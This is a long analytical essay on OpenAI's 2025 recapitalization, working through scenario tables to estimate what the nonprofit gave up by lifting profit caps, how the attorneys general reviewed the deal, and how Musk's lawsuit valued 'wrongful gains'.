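Did lifting the caps make OpenAI two or three times as valuable? OpenAI's best evidence is more about control than caps. According to Obsolete, OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. In the same article, Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times doesn't really limit a company's ability to raise money. He is surely right about that cap, but the later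 ones were much lower, and an investor offered at most six times her money on a company already worth $300 billion might well have gone elsewhere.

Zvi accepts that new investors may have needed uncapped shares, but sees no reason why Microsoft and the other early holders had to get them too. OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and left the old caps alone. Money Stuff noted that OpenAI could become an ordinary for-profit company while keeping Microsoft's peculiar claim. But keeping that claim would have made the new shares hard to price and sell.

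Zvi's alternative would have cost the charity much less, but it isn't clear that OpenAI could have adopted it. SoftBank's full investment depended on OpenAI replacing the payout order, and Microsoft could block major changes. Zvi dismisses the danger that earlier investors would have demanded refunds, and the figures support this view. According to Transformer, the investors of October 2024 could have reclaimed their $6.6 billion plus 9 percent interest. A year later their stake was worth about $18 billion (calculated). Even if the stake had lost half its value without the exchange, few would have wanted their money back.

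All in all, uncapped shares for new investors probably did raise V, but it's hard to believe that uncapping the old units doubled it.

### The value of a claim on unlikely outcomes

OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the exchange, below the caps of $1 trillion. The charity's old claim still had value, because that price was an average of many possible outcomes and the claim could have paid out in the best of them.

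The next table compares four sets of outcomes that all average $500 billion. It ignores discounting.

| Possible total payouts | Old claim, caps of $242 billion | Old claim, caps of $1 trillion | New 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion for certain | $258 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| 1 in 2 chance of $1 trillion, otherwise nothing | $379 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| 1 in 4 chance of $2 trillion, otherwise nothing | $440 billion | $250 billion | $130 billion |
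| 1 in 10 chance of $5 trillion, otherwise nothing | $476 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |

A shareholder would pay the same for 26 percent of OpenAI in every row, but the value of the charity's old claim ranges from zero to $476 billion. In the last two rows, the charity is worse off with either set of caps, even though the average payout is well below the $1.35 trillion threshold.

The truth was presumably closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. OpenAI was losing money in 2025, and investors paid a high price because they saw some chance of an enormous success. Zvi puts this strongly, writing that most of the money OpenAI makes in its possible futures comes from profits above $1 trillion. Nobody can check this, but the charity's old claim could have been very valuable even if he isn't exactly right.

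The same effect explains why, in late 2024, when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, valuation experts couldn't tell Transformer whether the charity was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. If OpenAI had been certain to pay out $157 billion, the charity would have received only its 2 percent, or about $3 billion. If OpenAI had a 1 in 10 chance of paying out $1.57 trillion, and nothing otherwise, the charity's old claim was worth $133 billion. Both figures are calculated assuming caps of $242 billion. Both cases fit the same valuation, so the experts' range was less absurd than it sounds.

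Rose Chan Loui, who directs a programme on nonprofit law at UCLA, used a tax filing to try to narrow the range. OpenAI's nonprofit had reported no "controlled entities", which she took to mean that it was entitled to at most half of future profits. That would have limited its share of the $157 billion to $78.5 billion. Her inference is hard to reconcile with the payout order, which would give the charity more than half of all payouts once they passed $484 billion. Perhaps the filing described only the charity's entitlement at the time, which was 2 percent of most profits.

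Zvi estimates that the charity lost more than $250 billion and finds a plausible case for more than $500 billion. At the October 2025 price, the first figure is possible if the old claim was worth at least $380 billion, roughly the second row of the table with the lower caps. The second figure isn't possible at that price, because the whole company was worth $500 billion and the charity kept $130 billion of it, so it can't have lost more than $370 billion. A loss of $500 billion requires a higher valuation, such as the $1 trillion Zvi mentions, at which OpenAI hoped to list its shares. At that valuation, with caps of $242 billion, the model gives a loss of $498 billion.

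The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Zvi quotes, spoke more cautiously of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The range is wide, but the caps are unpublished, so it is about as precise as an estimate can be. It doesn't cover the possibility that the charity gained overall, which would require both high caps and little chance of a very large success.

### Later investors, rising caps, dilution and the warrant

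Four other facts change the result. Some raise it and others lower it. The table applies each one separately to the model with caps of $242 billion.

| Change to the model | Charity's loss becomes | Result if V is $500 billion | Result if V is $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | $128 billion loss | $3.46 trillion loss |
| Investors of 2024 and 2025 hold 19 percent without caps | smaller | $33 billion loss | $2.51 trillion loss |
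| Every cap rises four times by 20 percent | smaller | $130 billion gain | $3.20 trillion loss |
| Dilution reduces the charity's stake to 22.1 percent | larger | $148 billion loss | $3.65 trillion loss |
| The warrant adds 5 percent of the company | smaller at very high V | $128 billion loss | $3.21 trillion loss |

In these calculations, with all four changes made at once, the charity gains about $110 billion at $500 billion and loses about $2.2 trillion at $5 trillion.

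The first change rests on the assumption that the newest investors would never have accepted caps. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, wrote that every investor's payouts had been capped "until recently", which suggests that the latest investors' payouts weren't. His column had earlier described Microsoft's $750 million from the October 2024 round as probably closer to ordinary shares. If this is right, those investors would have taken a percentage of every payout instead of adding a fixed amount to C. Their 19 percent share comes from an unofficial list of shareholders, so it is approximate. This change raises the threshold from $327 billion to $440 billion.

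If the newer investors did have caps, the charity's old claim would have shrunk by the amount of those caps in any very large outcome. Caps of six times their investment would total $280 billion, which the higher value of C already includes.

Dilution makes the charity's loss look larger than it should. The table reduces the new stake to account for shares OpenAI has sold since the exchange, but leaves the old claim unchanged. OpenAI would have needed that money under the old rules too, and raising it would have cost the charity something. The March 2026 investors put in $122 billion. With a cap of six times, they could have collected $732 billion, and if OpenAI did extremely well, all of it would have come from the charity. Under the new rules, the same round reduced the charity's stake by 3.7 percentage points, or about $185 billion of a $5 trillion payout. So for very large outcomes, selling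 ordinary shares costs the charity much less than promising capped returns. If OpenAI does only moderately well, selling shares costs the charity more, because the capped investors would have taken their money mainly from other capped holders.

The table uses the low estimate of 5 percent for the warrant, based on the Foundation's tax filing. The warrant would have to cover 69 percent of the company to make up the charity's whole loss at $5 trillion, or 54 percent with caps of $1 trillion (calculated). The unnamed negotiator's figure of "hundreds of billions of dollars" is far less than either stake would be worth.

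OpenAI may also have to be worth more than $5 trillion to trigger the warrant. On its structure page, OpenAI sets the condition as a more than tenfold rise in the share price, not in the company's total value. New investors have bought about 15 percent of OpenAI since the exchange. If the shares that existed in October 2025 were worth ten times as much, the company, including the new shares, would be worth about $5.9 trillion (calculated), and every future funding round will raise that figure. OpenAI also describes the rise as occurring "after 15 years", so the Foundation might have to wait until 2040 even if the shares reach that price much earlier.

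### The $30.9 trillion scenario

The largest published estimate of what was at stake comes from Obsolete, based on work by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Korinek used standard economic models to estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion ($1,250 trillion) and $71 quadrillion to the world. Under his assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have kept less than 1 percent of this under its cap, and nearly all the rest would have gone to the charity.

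Obsolete doesn't give the share of AGI's value that OpenAI was assumed to capture, but it works out at about 2.5 percent of the lowest estimate, or 0.04 percent of the highest (calculated). A leading AI company could easily capture 2.5 percent of the value of its technology, so the contentious part is how much AGI would be worth.

| Holder, if OpenAI pays out $30.9 trillion | Under the old caps of $242 billion | With the October 2025 shares |
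|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $0.09 trillion (0.3 percent) | $8.3 trillion (27 percent) |
| Employees and other investors | $0.15 trillion (0.5 percent) | $14.5 trillion (47 percent) |
| Charity | $30.7 trillion (99.2 percent) | $8.0 trillion (26 percent) |

The table's figures are calculated assuming no yearly increases in the caps, no dilution and no newer investors with uncapped shares. In this scenario the charity loses $22.6 trillion. A warrant for 5 percent of the company would return about $1.5 trillion of that. The statement about Microsoft also depends on when the money arrives. If all of Microsoft's caps rose by 20 percent a year from 2025, they would total about $330 billion by 2031, slightly more than 1 percent of $30.9 trillion.

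Zvi agrees with Obsolete that the exchange was unfair, but calls the calculation "deeply silly" and says nobody can base a valuation on it. One of Zvi's objections is that additional profits are worth less and less. A charity's second $10 trillion, for example, would do less good than its first.

OpenAI's valuation is also a reason to doubt the scenario. In October 2025, even a 2 percent chance of $30.9 trillion would have been worth $618 billion, more than investors were paying for the whole company. If we ignore the delay before any payoff, they can't have thought the scenario more than about 1.6 percent likely. At the latest valuation, the limit is about 4 percent (both calculated). Investors who discounted heavily for a long wait could have thought it more likely than these limits suggest.

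But even a small chance of such a sum matters a lot. If the chance is 1 percent, the scenario adds $309 billion to the average payout. The charity would have received $307 billion of that under its old claim, and it receives $80 billion under its new stake. Someone can therefore think $30.9 trillion is unlikely, but not practically impossible, and still conclude that the charity gave up something valuable.

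### Who received what the charity lost

This division of the transfer among the other holders assumes that OpenAI pays out $1 trillion in total. It also assumes that the 2023 caps apply, that the investors of 2024 and 2025 would have held uncapped shares either way, and that nobody has bought shares since the exchange. This scenario is roughly Zvi's alternative, in which new investors get uncapped terms and everyone else keeps the old caps.

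| Holder (all amounts calculated) | Old caps kept | October 2025 shares | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $92 billion | $270 billion | $178 billion more |
| Employees and earlier investors | $150 billion | $280 billion | $130 billion more |
| Investors of 2024 and 2025 | $190 billion | $190 billion | none |
| Charity | $568 billion | $260 billion | $308 billion less |

Of every dollar that the charity loses in this scenario, 58 cents goes to Microsoft and 42 cents to employees and earlier investors.

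Employees received most of those 42 cents. Money Stuff cites a Wall Street Journal breakdown of the old payout order in which 41 percent of profits went to employees and 8 percent to investors other than Microsoft. Together, these shares make up the 49 percent known from the 2023 documents. At that ratio, employees gained about $109 billion of the $130 billion. The unofficial shareholder lists from autumn 2025 give employees a slightly larger share of the older units, which would raise their gain to about $117 billion.

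The remaining $13 billion to $21 billion belongs to earlier investors, but probably not to Khosla Ventures and the others from 2019. Their combined 1 percent would be worth $10 billion, less than the $13.3 billion that their old caps allowed, so most of the gain must go to firms that bought older units later, for example in the 2023 tender offer.

The newer investors' gain from the charity's claim is zero on the assumption that they would have had uncapped shares anyway. If they had instead held units with a low cap, lifting the cap would have given them part of the charity's money too.

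The division depends heavily on the total payout and the caps. If OpenAI pays out only $500 billion, the charity loses $33 billion and employees and earlier investors lose $10 billion, all of it to Microsoft. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion after four yearly increases in every old cap, the charity loses $48 billion, employees and earlier investors lose $31 billion, and Microsoft gains all $79 billion. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion with the 2023 caps, the charity loses $2.5 trillion, split almost equally between Microsoft and the group of employees and earlier investors (all figures calculated). Microsoft gains in all four cases, while employees and earlier investors gain only in the two with the largest payouts relative to the caps.

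## Arguments over whether the gains belonged to the charity

OpenAI's critics say that the charity made a bad trade and that its directors had no right to make it. Their argument has five steps.

1. The charity owned all of OpenAI's profit above the caps.
2. That right was valuable in October 2025.
3. A charity's property may pass to private owners only for its full value.
4. The shares and the warrant were worth less than the right the charity gave up.
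5. The difference was therefore a transfer from the charity to OpenAI's investors and employees.

Among the critics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the exchange a theft, while the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the charity gave the money up voluntarily. The Midas Project's director, Tyler Johnston, warned in June 2025 that "each of us may be deprived of a slice of the future", according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Not For Private Gain (2025), from a group of former OpenAI employees and lawyers, says that dropping the caps would transfer "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to investors.

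The charity's own board approved the exchange, unanimously according to Zvi, so "theft" is the wrong word. A closer comparison is a trustee who sells a family trust's house for too little. The family can still complain, even though the house wasn't stolen.

### Who owned the profit above the caps

The best evidence for the charity's ownership comes from OpenAI's own lawyers. They described the charity's assets as mainly its "capped and residual equity stakes" in the for-profit arm in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The residual stake was the right to everything above the caps. The charity received the capped stake in 2019 in return for assets it gave the new for-profit arm. The capped stake presumably explains the 2 percent of profits that the charity was due before the others reached their caps.

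The charity therefore owned a claim on future profits, and OpenAI had warned its investors that there might never be any. The Midas Project overstated the certainty of this claim when it said humanity was "already entitled to" tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. But ordinary shares are also claims on profits that may never come, and that uncertainty wouldn't excuse a charity for giving them away.

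Johnston's "each of us" isn't literally true either, since no member of the public could have collected a share. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The strength of the public's claim therefore depended on how willing officials were to press it.

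### Whether the right was worth much in October 2025

One reply to the critics, that the caps were too high to matter, was a good argument in 2019 but not by October 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, about twice the total of the caps known from 2023.

A better reply is that the caps increased yearly, so a long delay could have left the charity with almost nothing. But this depends on contracts that OpenAI hasn't published, and the increase is well documented only for Microsoft.

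Altman replied in May 2025 that strong competitors had made the caps less relevant. But investors knew about those competitors and had still raised OpenAI's valuation from $157 billion to $300 billion in the previous six months. Ten days after his statement, OpenAI's lawyers warned California of a "serious, practical risk" that a few powerful people and companies would end up controlling AGI. This doesn't directly contradict Altman, since those few companies could include OpenAI's competitors, but profits shared among them could still be far above OpenAI's caps.

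The deal also suggests that the right had value. Without it, the charity's claim would have been about 2 percent of profits, or $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation, but the other holders let it have $130 billion. They probably conceded part of that so the attorneys general would not block the exchange, but they are unlikely to have conceded so much if they considered the right worthless.

### The full-value rule for charitable property

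Transformer explains that a charity's assets must serve its purpose, and that anyone who buys them for private gain must pay full market value. A museum may sell a $10 million painting to a collector for $10 million, because it can then spend the money on its work. If it sells the painting for $6 million, the collector gains $4 million in value that was meant to benefit the public.

A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned against OpenAI's plans on 9 April 2025. Fortune reported that the coalition's main concern was that the charity should receive fair market value. OpenAI's main reply, written by its lawyers, was that the recapitalization was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind". Altman had already said much the same.

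The lawyers made some good points about the petition's precedents. One case concerned telemarketers who raised money for charities under false pretences. In two others, charities had allegedly transferred assets to their own members, in one case for nothing. The petition also compared OpenAI to the nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, but the lawyers answered that California had a special statute for health facilities. None of these cases involved a charity that kept control of a company and received a large block of its shares.

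But the full-value rule could still apply despite this reply. In the same letter, the lawyers wrote that the charity would "exchange its current economic interests" for shares, and a charity can be underpaid in an exchange whether or not anyone calls it a sale. The lawyers also defended the 2019 transfer by saying that the charity had received fair market value, based on an independent valuation. It's hard to see why the charity should have needed a fair price for its assets in 2019 but not for its residual claim in 2025.

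Lawyers disagree over whether a charity must also be paid for giving up control. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, and Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit law programme there, told Transformer that a charity must be compensated for everything of value it loses, including control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, said there was no obligation to pay for control separately. Zvi has put the value of control alone at 20 to 40 percent of the company, according to Obsolete. If control was worth 26 percent or more, the charity's whole stake would have gone to pay for it, leaving nothing for the profits above the caps.

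This dispute mattered most under OpenAI's first plan, which would have ended the charity's control. In the final version the charity kept the power to appoint and remove directors, so it had much less to be compensated for, though it still lost some control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the charity no longer manages the business directly, and that shareholders can now also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

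Some critics want a stricter rule than full value for the charity. Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, says legal experts repeatedly told him that OpenAI had to prove the change would advance its mission. Under that rule, even a generous price isn't enough. Lovely suggests that a truly independent charity with $150 billion, campaigning for binding limits on advanced AI, might have met it. But this rule concerns OpenAI's purpose and doesn't measure how much of the investors' gain came from the charity.

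### Whether the shares and the warrant were enough

Neither side can prove its case on price. Not For Private Gain concluded in November 2025 that a full assessment was impossible because OpenAI had disclosed neither the current caps nor the full terms of the warrant. It proposed using the financial projections that OpenAI gave investors to compare the expected value of the charity's old and new rights. The group said it would be pleased if the new rights came close to the old ones in value, but it thought this unlikely and said that otherwise the exchange was a loss for the public. OpenAI already has the documents needed to make this comparison.

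The charity was underpaid on most assumptions that allow for a small chance of enormous success. But someone who believes that all the caps were rising quickly and that payouts were far away can reasonably conclude the opposite.

OpenAI's supporters can point out that the charity did better than early reports suggested. In late 2024, Transformer cited reports of a planned stake worth about $37.5 billion. That was 24 percent of OpenAI at the time, or about 21 percent after dilution in the 2025 funding round (calculated). The charity ended up with 26 percent and kept control. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen had asked the attorneys general to reject a $100 billion stake. The final stake was worth $130 billion.

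Zvi objects to this kind of comparison, arguing that if a mugger demands all your money and you talk him down to half, you haven't made a profit. He is right that the fair baseline is what the charity owned, not what somebody first proposed to give it. But his analogy assumes that the old right was worth about twice the new stake, which is the point in dispute.

Elon Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit in February 2025 is the only known bid for anything like the charity's interests. It equaled 37 percent of the value investors put on OpenAI a month later, excluding the new money they put in (calculated). That is well above the 26 percent stake the nonprofit received in the restructuring, but Musk was also bidding for full control. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham meant to disrupt the company's fundraising. Musk owned a competing company, so his offer is weak evidence of a fair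 price.

The charity also received a right to free services, which nobody has priced. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to give the Foundation the staff, AI models and research it reasonably needs, and lets the Foundation's board decide if the two disagree about how much that is. These services could be worth a lot to a charity that works on disease research, but it already had a good claim to them because it used to control the whole company.

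OpenAI most often replies by pointing to the size of the Foundation's endowment. Slashdot relays that the Foundation held $167 billion in equity and share rights at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It gave away only about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but it had held the new shares for just two months.

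The size of the charity's endowment doesn't show that the charity received fair value. A charity that sells a $300 billion asset for $167 billion has lost $133 billion, even though it still has a very large endowment. The endowment better supports a narrower point made by OpenAI's lawyers, that the exchange gave the charity "more immediate access to capital".

### Whether OpenAI needed to lift the caps to raise money

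The charity may have been underpaid, but the other holders' gain was not all at its expense if lifting the caps brought in money that made OpenAI more valuable. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it did, writing that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google had committed $75 billion, so OpenAI could have fallen behind without new investment.

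Obsolete describes the letter as blaming OpenAI's nonprofit governance. The lawyers' wording is more about the unusual kind of security that investors were being offered, so the letter supports the case for ordinary shares better than Obsolete's summary suggests. It still isn't strong evidence, because the lawyers wanted the attorney general's approval and named no investors or amounts.

Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, objected that capping returns at 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money. The table tests this with a hypothetical investor who put $1 million into OpenAI at the $300 billion valuation of March 2025. She sees a 1 in 5 chance that the company ends up worth $3 trillion and a 4 in 5 chance that she loses everything.

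| Cap offered | OpenAI's value when she reaches it | Her average payout | Most that the investors of 2024 and 2025 could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | $2 million | no limit |
| 100 times | $30 trillion | $2 million | $4.7 trillion |
| Six times | $1.8 trillion | $1.2 million | $280 billion |

These figures are calculated and ignore dilution. The 100-times cap costs the investor nothing, as Zingales says, but the lowest known cap, six times the investment, would have reduced her average payout by 40 percent.

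OpenAI could have capped the new investors' returns at 100 times their money instead of leaving them unlimited. That would have cost the investors almost nothing, but it wouldn't have done much for the charity either. The 2024 and 2025 rounds raised about $46.6 billion, so if the charity had to wait until every investor reached the cap, OpenAI might have had to pay out nearly $5 trillion first. When investors put in tens of billions of dollars, a cap high enough that they wouldn't mind it would leave little for the charity. This weakens Zingales's objection more than anything in OpenAI's letter does.

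The best evidence for OpenAI's position is SoftBank's contract, which let SoftBank withhold $20 billion unless OpenAI replaced its payout order. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, adds that people considered the ability to issue ordinary shares critical to raising the billions OpenAI would need next. OpenAI raised $122 billion five months later, far more than in any earlier round, though its rapid growth must have helped too.

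But OpenAI had itself agreed to SoftBank's deadline for ending the payout order, and then cited that deadline as a reason the order had to end. Obsolete makes a similar complaint about the "aggressive deadlines". SoftBank might have refused to invest on any other terms, so the condition could still reflect a real need. The contract can't prove this, though, because nobody knows what SoftBank would have accepted if OpenAI had insisted on keeping some of the caps.

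The need for new money also doesn't explain why the old units had to lose their caps. Zvi says OpenAI gave past investors hundreds of billions of dollars "in exchange for nothing". That is an overstatement in Microsoft's case, since it had a veto and gave up valuable rights. The funding argument is weakest for current and former employees, who had no veto, because lifting the caps on their old units raised no new money.

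Overall, the evidence supports OpenAI's position on uncapped shares for new investors, but it doesn't show that the charity had to bear so much of the cost of lifting the profit caps for everyone else.

### What the attorneys general decided

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. A spokesman for Jennings said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) that states rarely step in at this level, and usually do so over nonprofit hospitals. The two offices therefore had few precedents to follow and no precedent of this size.

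Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Company. Her office said the review aimed to ensure that the safety mission came first, that the charity kept control, and that the exchange treated the charity fairly, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology". She therefore did not accept the argument that, because nothing was being sold, the price was irrelevant.

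| | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the decision | statement of no objection | signed agreement with OpenAI |
| Financial adviser | Moelis & Company | unnamed advisers |
| Position on price | fair treatment was an aim of the review | relied on OpenAI's word that the exchange was fair |
| Value placed on the charity's old claim | none in the announcement | none |
| Minimum stake for the charity | none in the announced conditions | none |

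Nearly all the conditions concern control and safety. The charity appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. At least two of the charity's own directors must not sit on the company's board. A committee of the charity's board can stop the release of an AI model. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control or mission. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement.

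The attorneys general protected the charity's control of OpenAI much more carefully than its share of the money. The California agreement doesn't mention the 26 percent stake or the warrant. It gives the charity a veto over new shares of the special class that appoints directors, but not over ordinary funding rounds that dilute its financial stake.

California came closest to a statement about value in paragraph 22 of the agreement, where Bonta relies on OpenAI's representations in agreeing not to object, including that the exchange is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity. In paragraph 28, he adds that he is relying "solely" on what OpenAI provided. A lawyer from one of OpenAI's operating companies signed the agreement for the charity.

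"Fair or reasonable" is also a looser standard than full value. Bankers normally call a price fair if it falls within a range of defensible estimates, so a price at the low end could still count as fair. A year earlier, experts' estimates of what the charity was owed had ranged from about $1 billion to $100 billion.

Delaware doesn't appear to have published Moelis's analysis. Not For Private Gain went through Delaware's statement paragraph by paragraph but couldn't assess the price, so the statement presumably contains no valuation of the old right. Zvi is disappointed that both officials "found this deal adequate" for the charity, but California's text contains no such finding of its own.

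### What a decision not to object establishes

The decisions meant that the two officials would not try to stop the exchange, based on the facts OpenAI had given them. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. No judge examined the price. California's promise depends on OpenAI having left out no important facts, and Bonta reserved all his rights. By its terms, the agreement also doesn't determine anyone's rights in other litigation, so it couldn't settle Musk's lawsuit.

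The attorneys general's decisions are some evidence about the price. They could demand documents that outsiders have never seen, probably including the caps and the warrant. Their job was to protect the charity, and Jennings had a bank to check the figures. If the charity had been receiving a tenth of what it was owed, they would probably have noticed. But they might well have let a smaller shortfall pass, because an official who wins strong safety powers for a charity has reason not to risk them in a long court fight over money. Zvi himself thinks the control provisions, if OpenAI honours them, matter more than the charity's share of profits.

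Politics may have played a part too. Horwitz had predicted in 2024 that with sums like $150 billion, "the law has a way of getting weak". Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI is an important employer. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI wouldn't threaten to leave California if the state sued. But Obsolete reports that executives had told the Wall Street Journal it might leave if it didn't get its way. The first condition in the California agreement is that OpenAI keeps its headquarters in the state. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that commitment among the concessions Bonta had won. This doesn't show that he traded the charity's money for local jobs, but it does mean he had more than the charity to consider.

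The charity's board is an even less reliable check on the price. Eight members counted as independent, but Obsolete notes that three of them ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or could profit from its success. After the exchange, all but one of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the deal, reports that only two of the charity's 11 directors serve the charity alone, the second of them appointed in September 2026. Directors who owe duties to both sides may act in good faith, but their approval is poor evidence that the charity got the best price it could.

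OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by publishing the old caps, the warrant's terms and any valuation its board relied on. Its share-offering documents may not describe the caps, since the capped units no longer exist.

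## Musk's lawsuit to recover the gains

Elon Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years. In August 2024 he sued, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether the charity had been treated fairly. The case produced an estimate of $79 billion to $134 billion in "wrongful gains", but this does not measure the cost of lifting the profit caps.

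### The claims tried in Oakland

Musk began with 26 claims, and four against OpenAI were still due for trial in April 2026, according to a brief by OpenAI (2026). He then dropped the two fraud claims, according to BTW Media's *Judge questions Musk's $134bn OpenAI damages claim*. That left two claims against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI: breach of charitable trust, which means using money given for a charitable purpose for something else, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

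Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach, mainly through its $10 billion investment in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that clearing OpenAI would also clear Microsoft, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

She split the trial into two phases, Local News Matters reports. A jury would first give an advisory verdict on whether the defendants were liable, and she alone would then decide what they had to pay or change.

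In January, Musk asked for the money to go to him. In April, three weeks before the trial, he instead asked the court to return all "ill-gotten gains" to the charity, in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026). He also wanted Altman and Brockman to hand over their OpenAI equity and lose their posts, and the court to undo the October 2025 exchange.

Musk said he wanted any damages paid to the charity, but OpenAI's lawyers objected that the charity was a defendant and that the judge had already barred Musk from suing on its behalf. The judge doesn't seem to have accepted the change either. KTVU reports that she told Musk's lawyers either to proceed on the understanding that he would receive any damages or to drop the case. When Molo, his lead lawyer, told the jury in his closing argument that "we are not asking for money", she rebuked him and told the jurors that Musk was seeking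 damages.

### How Wazzan reached $134 billion

The estimate came from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist hired by Musk. He multiplied the value of OpenAI's for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the 50 to 75 percent of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk.

| Source of the money | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.5 billion | $109.4 billion |
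| Microsoft | $13.3 billion | $25.1 billion |
| Total | $78.8 billion | $134.5 billion |

The split comes from *The Trial of the Century* (2026), a ChatGPT Is Eating the World blog post about Musk's January filing. iAfrica, relaying a Bloomberg report, says Wazzan used OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. At that valuation, the nonprofit's 26.2 percent stake is worth $131 billion, and half of that matches the low figure for OpenAI, $65.5 billion. The high figure is more than 75 percent of $131 billion, which is about $98 billion, so Wazzan must have valued the nonprofit's interest at about $146 billion in that case (calculated), perhaps because he included the warrant.

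Wazzan took 26.2 percent of Microsoft's share of the company and again credited part of the result to Musk. OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) calls this double-counting, because the first calculation was already supposed to cover all gains due to Musk's contributions.

The most disputed number was the 50 to 75 percent. Wazzan based it on four things: Musk's share of the donations before he left in 2018, the stake proposed for him in 2017, his stake in his own AI company xAI, and his help with matters such as recruiting. The defendants made several good objections:

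- Wazzan never explained how much weight each factor had.
- The 2017 proposal assumed that Musk would invest another $100 million, which he never did.
- Wazzan used Musk's large stake in xAI and ignored his smaller stakes in other companies.
- He didn't work out what Altman, Brockman, Sutskever or anyone else had contributed.
- He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma, but admitted in his deposition that he didn't know who Kingma was.

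Musk provided a lot of the early money. One of OpenAI's experts told the jury that the nonprofit had turned $60 million into $200 billion. If the $60 million was the total of the nonprofit's donations, Musk gave 63 percent of it (calculated), which is within Wazzan's range. But a donation doesn't entitle the donor to a share of whatever the charity later owns; for example, someone who gives a university half the money for its first building has no claim to half its endowment a century later.

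At a hearing in March, the judge suggested that Wazzan was taking "numbers out of the air" for his estimate, and when she asked herself whether she found his work convincing, she answered "Not really", according to Capacity's *$134bn OpenAI lawsuit backfires* (2026). She still let him testify. She explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that she had to decide whether his method was reliable enough to be heard, not whether she agreed with it. Because start-ups are hard to value and the facts were unusual, she allowed an unusual method. She left the double-counting problem until after the trial.

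### Why the estimate doesn't measure the effect of lifting the caps

To estimate what Musk's donations had grown into, Wazzan started with what the charity owned after the exchange. The cost of lifting the caps depends instead on what the charity gave up, and one amount can rise while the other falls.

The next table shows this for three possible versions of the exchange. It assumes that OpenAI pays out $500 billion in total and that the old caps added up to $242 billion, so the charity would have received $258 billion under its old claim. It leaves out the warrant and the Microsoft part of Wazzan's estimate.

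| Charity's share after the exchange | Value of that share | "Wrongful gain" by Wazzan's method | What the charity loses in the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $50 billion | $25 to $38 billion | $208 billion |
| 26.2 percent | $131 billion | $66 to $98 billion | $127 billion |
| 51.6 percent | $258 billion | $129 to $194 billion | nothing |

The calculated amounts of "wrongful gain" increase with what the charity receives in the exchange, so if the charity had given up its claim for nothing, the estimate would have been zero, even though the other holders would have gained the most.

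The Microsoft part has a similar problem because Wazzan's method doesn't use Microsoft's old cap. It gives the same answer whether the cap was $92 billion or $920 billion. His range of $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion is close to the $25 billion to $31 billion by which Microsoft's stake exceeded its cap in October 2025, but only by coincidence.

The estimate made even less sense once Musk asked for the money to go to the charity. When OpenAI's lawyers asked Wazzan in his deposition how much of the OpenAI figure, $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion, was a gain by the nonprofit, he said "all of it." The charity would have been paying that amount to itself, and only the Microsoft part would have been new money for it. Under Musk's January request, by contrast, the charity would have lost at least half of its stake to Musk.

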